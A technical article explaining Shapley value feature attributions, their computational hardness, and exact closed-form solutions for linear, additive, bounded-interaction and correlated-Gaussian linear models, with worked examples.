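# Exact Shapley attributions for linear models and linear recurrent networks

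## Shapley values as feature attributions and why they are costly

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input feature, positive if the feature's value raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. If a credit model gives an applicant a score of 0.7 and the average score is 0.5, an attribution splits the difference of 0.2 among income, age, debts and the model's other inputs. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, are one rule for making this split. They credit each feature with its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be revealed to the model. In general, each added feature doubles the work of computing that average. For a linear model, the calculation reduces to a one-line formula. It also takes little computation for some recurrent networks (models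 that read a sequence item by item and carry a state forward), as long as the state evolves linearly.

### Shapley's division problem

The rule is older than its use in machine learning. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, asked what the prospect of having to play a game is worth to each player. He described a game by a number $v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, meaning every subset of the player set $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$: the amount that the members of $S$ can secure together. When player $i$ joins $S$, the total changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution to $S$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all the coalitions that lack $i$:

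$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The weights look arbitrary until one imagines the players arriving in a random order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined the value in just this way. Line the players up at random, with all orders equally likely, and take the expected marginal contribution of $i$ to the set of players ahead of it:

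$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \bigl(v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O))\bigr)$$

Here $O$ runs over the $n!$ orders, and $\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in $O$. The two formulas agree because $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the orders put the members of $S$ before $i$ and the other players after it. For three players, Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, give weights of 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either one of the others, and 1/3 for joining both.

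Exactly one rule satisfies the following four axioms, and it is the Shapley value.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

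Shapley needed only three axioms, because his version of efficiency already ensured that players who add nothing receive nothing. With the plain form of efficiency above, the dummy axiom is also needed, because splitting the total equally among all players satisfies the other three.

### From players to features

To explain a prediction with Shapley values, we treat the features as players and define the value function $v(S)$ as the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) argues for this approach with a small example. General-purpose methods of the time masked one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The model $x_1$ OR $x_2$ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1), and masking either bit leaves the output at 1 because the other bit guarantees it. These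 methods therefore give both features zero, which cannot be right, since the output is 1 entirely because of those two features.

Shapley values take every subset of the features into account. Suppose a model outputs the OR of two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we want to explain its output when both bits are 1. With neither bit known, the expected output is 3/4, because three of the four possible inputs give 1. Knowing that either bit is 1 makes the output certain, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. Each bit's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the bits can be revealed.

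| Order of revealing | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1/4 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The shares add up to 1/4, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the expected output of 3/4. Averaging is necessary because the two features interact, since $x_1$ contributes 1/4 if $x_2$ is still unknown and nothing if $x_2$ is already in the coalition. If each feature contributed the same amount to every coalition, a single order would be enough. This is the case for linear models, which is why they have a one-line formula.

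Earlier methods needed a lot of computation to evaluate $v(S)$. In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko retrained the classifier on each subset of features. The 2010 method keeps the trained model as it is and averages its output over the possible values of the ignored features, treating them all as equally likely. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) covers regression as well as classification and defines $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the known values.

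Most practitioners know the method as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), after a first version in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). They observed that six existing explanation methods all produce a constant plus one number for each feature present. They then asked for three properties. The constant and the numbers must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), and an absent feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, its attribution must not fall (consistency). Among methods of this additive form, only Shapley values have all three properties.

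That theorem determines the division only after $v$ has been chosen, and it doesn't specify how to choose $v$. A model usually cannot run on an input with missing features, so those features must be replaced with something, and different replacements give different games with different Shapley values. Herren and Hahn describe an ongoing dispute about this issue. Some critics consider Shapley values an awkward fit for interpreting models, while defenders reply that users must work out which variety suits their problem.

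### Three ways to leave a feature out

Let $x$ be the input under explanation, $\bar S$ the set of features outside $S$, and $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from another input $z$. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three value functions. Baseline Shapley values use one fixed reference input $r$:

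$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S; r_{\bar S})$$

Interventional Shapley values, which some papers call marginal, draw the missing features from the data distribution $D$ without regard to the known ones, and average the output:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,\bigl[f(x_S; z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Conditional Shapley values average only over inputs that agree with $x$ on the known features:

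$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

By additivity, the interventional Shapley values are the average of the baseline Shapley values over references drawn from $D$. The conditional version differs because a known feature can carry information about a missing one.

The difference appears in the OR model when its bits depend on each other. Suppose the bits agree with probability 3/4, so that (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 3/8, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 1/8. The output to be explained is 1, at the input (1, 0), and the baseline version uses (0, 0) as its reference.

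| | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v(\varnothing)$ | 0 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| $v(\{1\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $v(\{2\})$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $v(\{1,2\})$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 1 | 7/16 | 9/16 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0 | −1/16 | −3/16 |

The last two columns differ only in the entry where just $x_2 = 0$ is known. The output then depends on $x_1$. The interventional average uses the marginal probability that $x_1 = 1$, which is 1/2, while the conditional average uses the probability given $x_2 = 0$, which is 1/4 because the bits tend to agree. The conditional attribution to $x_2$ is therefore more negative, because it includes the information $x_2$ gives about $x_1$ as well as the effect of $x_2$ in the model.

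When the features are independent this gap closes, and the proof takes one line. For discrete features,

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \sum_{z_{\bar S}} P(z_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = \sum_{z_{\bar S}} P(z_{\bar S})\, f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = v_{\text{int}}(S),$$

where the middle step uses independence to drop the condition. The two games then agree on every coalition, so they have the same Shapley values. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.

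The label "SHAP" is used for more than one of these versions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but to compute them they assume independent features, which yields the interventional version. Optionally, they also assume a linear model, which lets them replace missing features by their means and yields a baseline version. According to Marzouk and colleagues, the popular algorithms KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute interventional values. When features are correlated, the software may well compute a different quantity from the one defined in 2017.

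### The cost of brute force

The direct way to compute Shapley values is to tabulate $v(S)$ for every coalition and apply the subset formula. One table serves all the features, but it has $2^n$ entries. For $n = 20$, that is 1,048,576 entries, which take about 17 minutes to compute at a millisecond each. For $n = 100$, it is roughly $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ entries, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Enumerating the feature orders would take even longer, since 20 features have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders.

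A single entry can take many runs of the model. A baseline entry takes one, but an interventional entry takes one for each input in the average, so with a background sample of 1,000 rows, the million entries for $n = 20$ take a billion runs. If the average covers every combination of $n$ binary features, a coalition of size $k$ needs $2^{n-k}$ terms, and the whole table needs $3^n$, about 3.5 billion for $n = 20$. Conditional entries also require finding the conditional distribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko called the exact computation "infeasible for practical use" and estimated the values by random sampling instead.

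Shapley values can sometimes be computed without a table of exponential size. In his 1967 paper Shapley solved a game in which a landlord owns a cornfield and $n - 1$ peasants can work it. The crop is worth $g(\ell)$ with $\ell$ labourers, and without the landlord there is no crop. In a random order the landlord is equally likely to be in any position $k$, where the landlord's marginal contribution is $g(k-1)$. The landlord's value is therefore $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g(k-1)$, and the peasants share the rest equally. This sum has only $n$ terms, although the game has $2^n$ coalitions, because the peasants are interchangeable and only the number working matters. Lundberg and Lee report a similar shortcut for a model that outputs the largest of its inputs, where sorting the inputs reduces the running time to the order of $n^2$.

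### Hardness results and their limits

Whether a class of models allows a shortcut is a question for complexity theory, which studies how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For Shapley values, the input consists of the model, the distribution or reference, and the instance to explain. The problem is tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm computes the values exactly.

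The labels NP-hard, coNP-hard and #P-hard mark problems for which few computer scientists expect a polynomial-time algorithm to exist, though no one has proved that such algorithms are impossible. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short certificate can prove a "yes". One example is whether a logical formula is true on at least one input, since anyone can check a proposed input quickly, though finding one may take a long search. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. The class coNP contains the questions for which a short certificate can prove a "no". For example, a single input that makes a formula false disproves the claim that the formula is true on every input. Problems at least as hard as everything in coNP are coNP-hard. The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as how many inputs make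 a formula true, and #P-hard problems are at least as hard as all of them. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero shows that one does.

The efficiency axiom links Shapley values to counting. Take a model with output 0 or 1 on $n$ independent fair bits. Its interventional Shapley values add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]$, so anyone who can compute them can also compute $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and multiplying by $2^n$ gives the number of inputs on which the model outputs 1. Computing these values exactly is therefore #P-hard for any class of models that can express arbitrary logical formulas. This argument does not apply to baseline values, since $v_{\text{base}}(\varnothing)$ is a single run of the model, but Marzouk and colleagues prove by other arguments that they are also hard to compute for several kinds of neural network. For the same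 model, the difficulty can also depend on the value function. For decision trees whose inputs follow a hidden Markov model (a distribution generated by an unobserved state that moves step by step), the same paper proves that baseline and interventional values can be computed in polynomial time but that conditional values are #P-hard.

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that, unless the standard conjectures fail, no exact algorithm is fast on every instance in the class. The proofs often rely on instances that encode logical puzzles, which may not resemble any model trained on data. A class can be hard even if most of its members, or all the ones a practitioner meets, are easy. Any larger class that contains a hard class is also hard, so a broad class such as "neural networks" can be hard because of a small subset of its members. Hardness of the exact problem also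 does not imply that a good approximation is hard to compute, which requires a separate proof.

The results also concern how running time grows with the number of features, so exact computation can still be feasible when that number is small and fixed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko computed exact contributions for their synthetic data sets, which had between four and eight features and so at most 256 coalitions, whatever the classifier. Polynomial-time algorithms are called tractable, but they can still be slow. One that takes $n^{10}$ steps needs about ten trillion of them at $n = 20$, far more than the million entries of the brute-force table.

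## Linear regression: the closed-form solution

A linear regression model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j$$

No feature's effect depends on the value of another, so the Shapley value is an average of identical marginal contributions. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ in the data, the interventional Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i).$$

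### Derivation

In the interventional value function, each missing feature turns into its mean, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\Bigl[b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j z_j\Bigr] = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j$$

When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, only its own term changes, from $w_i \mu_i$ to $w_i x_i$:

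$$v_{\text{int}}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{\text{int}}(S) = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $S$. The Shapley formula multiplies this number by the weights $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$ and adds up the results, so it remains to show that the weights sum to one. There are $\binom{n-1}{k}$ coalitions of size $k$ that lack $i$, each with weight $k!\,(n-k-1)!/n!$, so their weights sum to $1/n$. The size $k$ takes $n$ values, from 0 to $n-1$, so the total is one.

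For baseline Shapley values, the reference $r$ takes the place of the means, and the same steps give $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - r_i)$. The interventional values of a linear model are therefore its baseline values with the vector of means as the reference. This holds even if that vector is not a possible input, such as when a binary feature has a mean of 0.4. One run of the model at the mean thus replaces a run for every row of the background sample.

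Lundberg and Lee call the result Linear SHAP and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier. They give the constant added to the attributions as $b$, which is correct only if $\sum_j w_j \mu_j = 0$, for instance when every feature has mean zero. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(\mu)$, so the constant must be $f(\mu) = b + \sum_j w_j \mu_j$. The SHAP library's documentation has the correct version, in which the attributions add up to the output minus its expected value.

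### A worked example

The model $f(x) = 3 + 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ outputs $3 + 8 - 1 + 5 = 15$ at the input $(4, 1, 10)$ and $3 + 6 - 2 + 3 = 10$ at the means $(3, 2, 6)$.

| Feature | Weight | Value | Mean | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 × −1 = 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

The attributions add up to 5, which is 15 − 10. The second feature has a negative weight but a positive attribution, because its value is below average. The third has the smallest weight and ties for the largest attribution, because its value is furthest from its mean.

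The definition gives the same answer. These are the six orders in which the features can be revealed, with the value function just before and just after $x_2$ joins:

| Order | Before $x_2$ | After $x_2$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 14 | 15 | 1 |
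| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 12 | 13 | 1 |

With 100 features, the formula takes 100 subtractions and 100 multiplications, and no table of coalitions.

### Dependence between features

The derivation needs no assumption about how the features relate to one another, because the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent. The interventional values of a linear model therefore depend on the data only through the $n$ feature means. Two data sets with the same means give the same attributions for the same model and input, even if the features are independent in one data set and nearly identical in the other.

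Many papers nevertheless attach an independence condition to the formula. The condition comes from the conditional definition, in which a missing feature contributes $w_j\,\mathbb{E}[z_j \mid z_S = x_S]$. Lundberg and Lee assume independence to replace this expectation with $\mu_j$, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) assumes it for the same step in its proof. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that the Shapley axioms require a separate attribution for each output of a multi-output model, and extends the linear formula to such models, again for independent features. The condition is unnecessary for interventional values, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by Chen, Janizek and colleagues states the formula for them without it.

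Marzouk and colleagues prove that interventional and baseline Shapley values of linear regression models can be computed in polynomial time when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model. They present this as relaxing the independence requirement of LinearSHAP, the SHAP library's method for linear models. The result is correct, but these values never required independence. Computing them requires only the feature means, which are easy to find for a hidden Markov model by multiplying the initial distribution of the hidden state by the transition matrix once per step, then averaging the feature's value over the states. Independence does matter for conditional values, which the theorem does not cover.

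Their proof does treat a somewhat wider class of models, in which a discrete feature has a separate weight $w_{i,d}$ for each value $d$ it can take. These models have a direct solution as well:

$$\phi_i = w_{i,x_i} - \sum_d P(x_i = d)\, w_{i,d}$$

This requires only the marginal distribution of feature $i$. Marzouk and colleagues instead convert the model into a weighted automaton, which scores a sequence by multiplying one matrix per symbol, and apply their general algorithm. Their conversion has a small error. The automaton follows a single chain of states with weight $w_{i,d}$ at step $i$, so it multiplies the weights when it should add them. In their two-feature example, the weights for the input (0, 0) are 1 and −1, so the regression output is 0, but the automaton gives −1. Adding a second copy of the chain fixes this. Every path starts in the first copy and crosses to the second exactly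 once, taking the weight of the step where it crosses, so the sum over all paths is the sum of the weights. The polynomial-time result still holds with this correction.

### Averages over the data

Marzouk and colleagues also study global attributions, which they define as the average of a feature's attribution over the data distribution. For the interventional values of a linear model, this average is

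$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\phi_i] = w_i\,(\mathbb{E}[x_i] - \mu_i) = 0.$$

Averaged over random inputs, the signed interventional Shapley value of every feature in a linear model is zero, whatever its weight. If $x_1$ in the worked example is 1 half of the time and 5 the other half, its attribution is −4 or 4, and the two cancel. When the features are independent, the average is zero for every model. Combining known values from one random input with missing values from another then gives a random input from the same distribution, so $v_{\text{int}}(S)$ averages to $\mathbb{E}[f]$ for every $S$. Baseline Shapley values for a linear model average to $w_i(\mu_i - r_i)$, which depends on how far the reference is from the mean and can be zero for a feature the model uses heavily. A fast algorithm for the signed average is therefore of little use for linear models.

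Averaging the magnitudes avoids the cancellation and gives $|w_i|\,\mathbb{E}|x_i - \mu_i|$, which is 4 for $x_1$ above. Chen and colleagues use average magnitudes to rank genes by importance in a linear model. If the features are normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the average magnitude is about $0.8\,|w_i|\,\sigma_i$, so it ranks features in the same order as the standardised coefficients of classical regression.

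### Additive models

The proof never used the fact that a feature's effect is a straight line, only that the effects add up. It therefore also covers additive models, $f(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, in which each component $f_j$ can be any function of its one feature:

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(x_i^{*})],$$

where $x_i^{*}$ is a random draw of feature $i$ from the data. The baseline version is $f_i(x_i) - f_i(r_i)$. Dependence between features still makes no difference, but the means no longer suffice. Suppose $f_1(x_1) = x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is again 1 or 5 with equal probability. The component's mean is $(1 + 25)/2 = 13$, while its value at the mean is $3^2 = 9$. At $x_1 = 4$ the interventional value is therefore 16 − 13 = 3, but the baseline value with the mean as reference is 16 − 9 = 7.

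The computation time now depends on how hard it is to average each component. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) classify the cases for independent features in *Additive Models Explained*. If each feature takes its values from a small fixed set, the calculation takes polynomial time for any components, because one can evaluate each component at every value. Splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces, also allow polynomial time because polynomials have exact integrals. If the components are neural networks or boosted trees (sums of many decision trees), and the features are continuous or can take any whole-number value in a large range, Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in #P.

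A function of a single number can be hard to average because a number with $q$ binary digits has $2^q$ possible values. A neural network can extract the digits, treat them as $q$ separate logical variables, and evaluate a formula on them. The mean of its output then gives the number of settings that make the formula true. The result for boosted trees is harder to reconcile with the trees in common use. If each split compares the feature with a threshold, a sum of trees in one feature is a step function with at most as many jumps as there are thresholds. Its mean is then a short sum, provided the probability of each interval is easy to compute. The hardness must come from trees with more complicated splits, such as splits on individual binary digits.

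In practice, the hard cases are easy to avoid. Bassan and colleagues note that many additive-model pipelines already group feature values into bins, which turns a hard input domain into an easy one. This relies on the additive structure. For neural networks that mix their features, the problem is #P-complete even when each feature has only a few values. The classification also assumes that the Shapley values explain the score itself. If a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no answer, computing them is #P-complete for all of these additive models.

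### Interactions of bounded order

This argument fails when features interact, but the problem is limited if each interaction involves only a few features. Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, define the order of a model as the number of features in its largest interaction. An additive model has order 1, and a sum of decision trees of depth 4 has order at most 4.

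The method requires a value function for which the value of a sum of models is the sum of their values, and features that a model does not use have no effect on its value. Baseline and interventional value functions have both properties. The conditional value function lacks the second, because an unused feature can carry information about a used one.

If the separate terms of the model are available, one can compute the Shapley values of each term and add them up. A term with $k$ features needs only $2^k$ evaluations, however many features the whole model has. If only the order is available, Hu and Wang can still compute exact values from the model's outputs. For models of order 2, any coalition $S$ without $i$ gives

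$$\phi_i = \tfrac12\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(N \setminus S) - v(N \setminus (S \cup \{i\}))\bigr].$$

The formula works because a pairwise interaction between $i$ and $j$ makes the contribution of $i$ depend only on whether $j$ is already known. In a random order, $j$ comes before $i$ half the time. The two brackets use complementary coalitions, so every other feature is known in exactly one of them, and averaging the brackets gives every interaction the right weight.

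With the reference (3, 2, 6) as the baseline, adding the term $x_1 x_2$ to the worked example raises the output to 19 at $x$ and to 16 at the reference. The formula for $x_1$ requires two more runs of the model, which give $v(\{1\}) = 20$ and $v(\{2,3\}) = 16$. The attribution of $x_1$ is therefore $\tfrac12(20 - 16) + \tfrac12(19 - 16) = 3.5$. The same steps give −2.5 for $x_2$ and 2 for $x_3$, and the three attributions add up to 19 − 16 = 3.

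Interactions also make interventional values sensitive to dependence between features. The mean of $x_1 x_2$ is $\mu_1\mu_2 + c$, where $c$ is the covariance, so the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $c/2$ lower than they would be if the features were independent. Hu and Wang show that if the features are independent and each interaction term averages to zero over any one of its features, a term's value at $x$ splits equally among its features. For example, the model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, with independent features of mean zero, gives $\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac12 x_1 x_2$.

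For order $K \geq 3$, Hu and Wang use only the smallest and largest coalitions. Let $d_m$ be the average marginal contribution of feature $i$ to coalitions of size $m$, and let $q$ be $(K-1)/2$ rounded down. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{m=0}^{q} a_m\,(d_m + d_{n-m-1}),$$

where the coefficients $a_m$ depend on $n$ and $q$ alone and solve a small system of linear equations. For orders 3 and 4, the system gives $a_0 = (7-n)/12$ and $a_1 = (n-1)/12$. With 20 features these are −13/12 and 19/12, so some contributions have negative weights, which the original Shapley formula never has. The calculation needs the value function only for coalitions with at most two members or at most two absentees. There are 422 of these for 20 features, compared with about a million in the full table. In general, the number of coalitions grows like $n^{q+1}$, which is polynomial for any fixed order but no improvement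 when the order is close to $n$.

Hu and Wang timed their method on 10,000 inputs with 20 features. At order 4, the exact formula took 0.84 seconds, while sampling 100 orderings took 4.6 seconds and gave only estimates. At order 6, the exact formula took between 5.6 and 5.9 seconds and sampling took about 5, so the exact formula was no longer faster. Adding up the separate terms took about half a second at order 6, but the terms of a trained model are often unavailable.

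### Objections and replies

Attributions depend on the reference. In the original linear example, the attributions are 8, −1 and 5 with the zero vector as reference, and −2, 0 and 0 with (5, 1, 10), so the same value $x_1 = 4$ can have a positive or negative attribution. The usual explanation is that an attribution explains why the output is 15 and not some other number, and the reference determines that other number. For a linear model, switching from $r$ to $r'$ changes feature $i$'s attribution by $w_i(r_i - r'_i)$ for every input, so the difference between two people's attributions for the same feature stays the same. The ranking of features within one prediction can change, however, so the choice of reference needs justification.

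The zero vector is often an arbitrary baseline, because the position of zero can depend on the unit of measurement. If a model has a weight of 0.9 per degree Celsius, a temperature of 20 °C gets an attribution of 18 relative to zero. The same model in Fahrenheit has a weight of 0.5 per degree, so the same temperature, 68 °F, gets an attribution of 34. If the baseline is instead a mean temperature of 15 °C (59 °F), the attribution is 4.5 in both units.

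Another objection is that a feature at its mean gets zero attribution, however large its weight. In the worked example, $x_1$ has the largest weight in the model, but its attribution would be zero if it were 3. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) raises a similar objection about classifiers. It defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. It then shows that relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero and irrelevant features a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

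An example classifier from Huang and Marques-Silva has both problems. It outputs $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. If all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are as follows.

| Input | Output | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 | $x_1, x_2$ |

At (1, 1, 1), $x_1$ gets an attribution of zero because its contributions cancel. Learning that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by 1/4 if only $x_2$ is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only $x_3$ is known. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that such zeros lead people to overlook important features, and suggests that some coalitions should not count.

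In a linear model, all of a feature's marginal contributions to a single prediction are equal, so none cancel. Excluding some coalitions and rescaling the remaining coalition weights would therefore leave the attributions unchanged. An interventional value of zero means that the feature's weight is zero or that its value equals the mean. A feature the model does not use always gets zero, but half of the critique still applies, because a feature at its mean also gets zero even if the exact output depends on it. Relevance concerns whether guaranteeing the output requires the feature, while the Shapley value measures how far the feature moves the output from its average. A zero alone therefore does not show that the model ignores the feature, and showing the weights next to the attributions would prevent this misreading.

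The attributions add no information to the weights, the means and the input, and Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But the formula puts all the features in the units of the output, so they can be compared for a particular person, which raw weights don't allow. Chen and colleagues tested this use on loan data. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their means in that order. The predicted log-odds of default, which are linear in the features, fell much further with interventional values than with conditional ones. This follows from the formula, because setting a feature to its mean lowers the linear score by exactly $\phi_i$. The experiment confirms that the attributions describe the model, but it does not show that real applicants could change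 those features or would benefit from the ranking.

The formula is also a useful test for software that estimates Shapley values by sampling feature orders. For a linear model with an exact interventional or baseline value function, a single order gives the exact Shapley values, so any differences between runs point to an error in the code.

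## Linear regression with correlated features

Conditional Shapley values do not follow the one-line formula when the features of a linear model carry information about one another. In the interventional version, a missing feature counts at its mean $\mu_j$. In the conditional version, it counts at its expected value given the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j\,\mathbb{E}[z_j \mid z_S = x_S]$$

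Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Learning that a house is large also raises the expected number of rooms, so if floor area comes first, it gets credit for some of the rooms. If the number of rooms comes first, a large floor area is less of a surprise and gets less credit. In general, when feature $i$ joins $S$, the value changes by

$$w_i\bigl(x_i - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid x_S]\bigr) + \sum_{j \notin S \cup \{i\}} w_j\bigl(\mathbb{E}[z_j \mid x_{S \cup \{i\}}] - \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid x_S]\bigr).$$

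Both parts depend on $S$, so the marginal contributions differ between coalitions and a single order is no longer enough.

### Two Gaussian features

Let two normally distributed (Gaussian) features have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$. The expected value of either one is then $\rho$ times the value of the other, which gives

$$v(\varnothing) = b, \qquad v(\{1\}) = b + w_1x_1 + \rho w_2x_1,$$
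$$v(\{2\}) = b + w_2x_2 + \rho w_1x_2, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

The first feature contributes $(w_1 + \rho w_2)x_1$ if it comes first and $w_1(x_1 - \rho x_2)$ if it comes second. The average of the two is

$$\phi_1 = w_1x_1 + \tfrac12\rho\,(w_2x_1 - w_1x_2).$$

The second feature gets $w_2x_2$ minus the same correction, so correlation moves credit between the features without changing the total.

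For example, when $w = (2, 0)$, $x = (1, 1)$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the second feature gets a quarter of the credit even though the model does not use it.

| Order of revealing | Contribution of $x_1$ | Contribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 2 | 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If $x_2$ comes first, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5 and the expected output from 0 to 1. At $x = (1, -1)$ the attributions are 2.5 and −0.5, because $x_2 = -1$ lowers the expected value of $x_1$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the two features become equal and each attribution approaches half of the total, whatever the weights.

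### Any number of Gaussian features

A linear model's expected output is its output at the expected input, so $v(S)$ requires only the conditional means. For Gaussian features with mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, these have an explicit form:

$$v(S) = b + w_S^\top x_S + w_{\bar S}^\top\bigl[\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)\bigr]$$

The block $\Sigma_{SS}$ holds the covariances among the known features, and $\Sigma_{\bar S S}$ holds those between the missing and known features. The matrix $\Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the coefficients for predicting the missing features from the known ones by linear regression.

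The input enters $v(S)$ only through $x_S$, multiplied by numbers that do not depend on $x$. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of such terms, so the attributions are linear in the input:

$$\phi = A\,(x - \mu)$$

For the two standardised features above, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} w_1 + \tfrac12\rho w_2 & -\tfrac12\rho w_1 \\ -\tfrac12\rho w_2 & w_2 + \tfrac12\rho w_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

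Each column adds up to that feature's weight, as efficiency requires. For interventional values, $A$ has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues use this linearity to do the exponential computation only once. Their exact method takes on the order of $n^3 2^n$ steps to fill in the matrix, which is about 8 billion for 20 features and $7 \times 10^{16}$ for 40. After that, each new input takes only $n^2$ multiplications.

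### The SHAP library's correlation option

The SHAP library offers these values through its "Impute" setting, which replaces an older option named "correlation_dependent". According to SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation*, the calculation over all subsets is intractable for more than a few features, so the library estimates the matrix from random orderings, 1,000 by default. In each ordering, it reveals the features one at a time and updates the previous step's inverse of $\Sigma_{SS}$, which takes less computation than inverting a new matrix. It then averages the resulting coefficients and reuses the matrix for every input.

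Chen and colleagues found that the estimates converge immediately when the features are independent and more slowly as correlation rises. In the two-feature case, the two possible contributions of $x_1$ differ by $\rho(w_2x_1 + w_1x_2)$, so they are equal when $\rho = 0$ and need no averaging.

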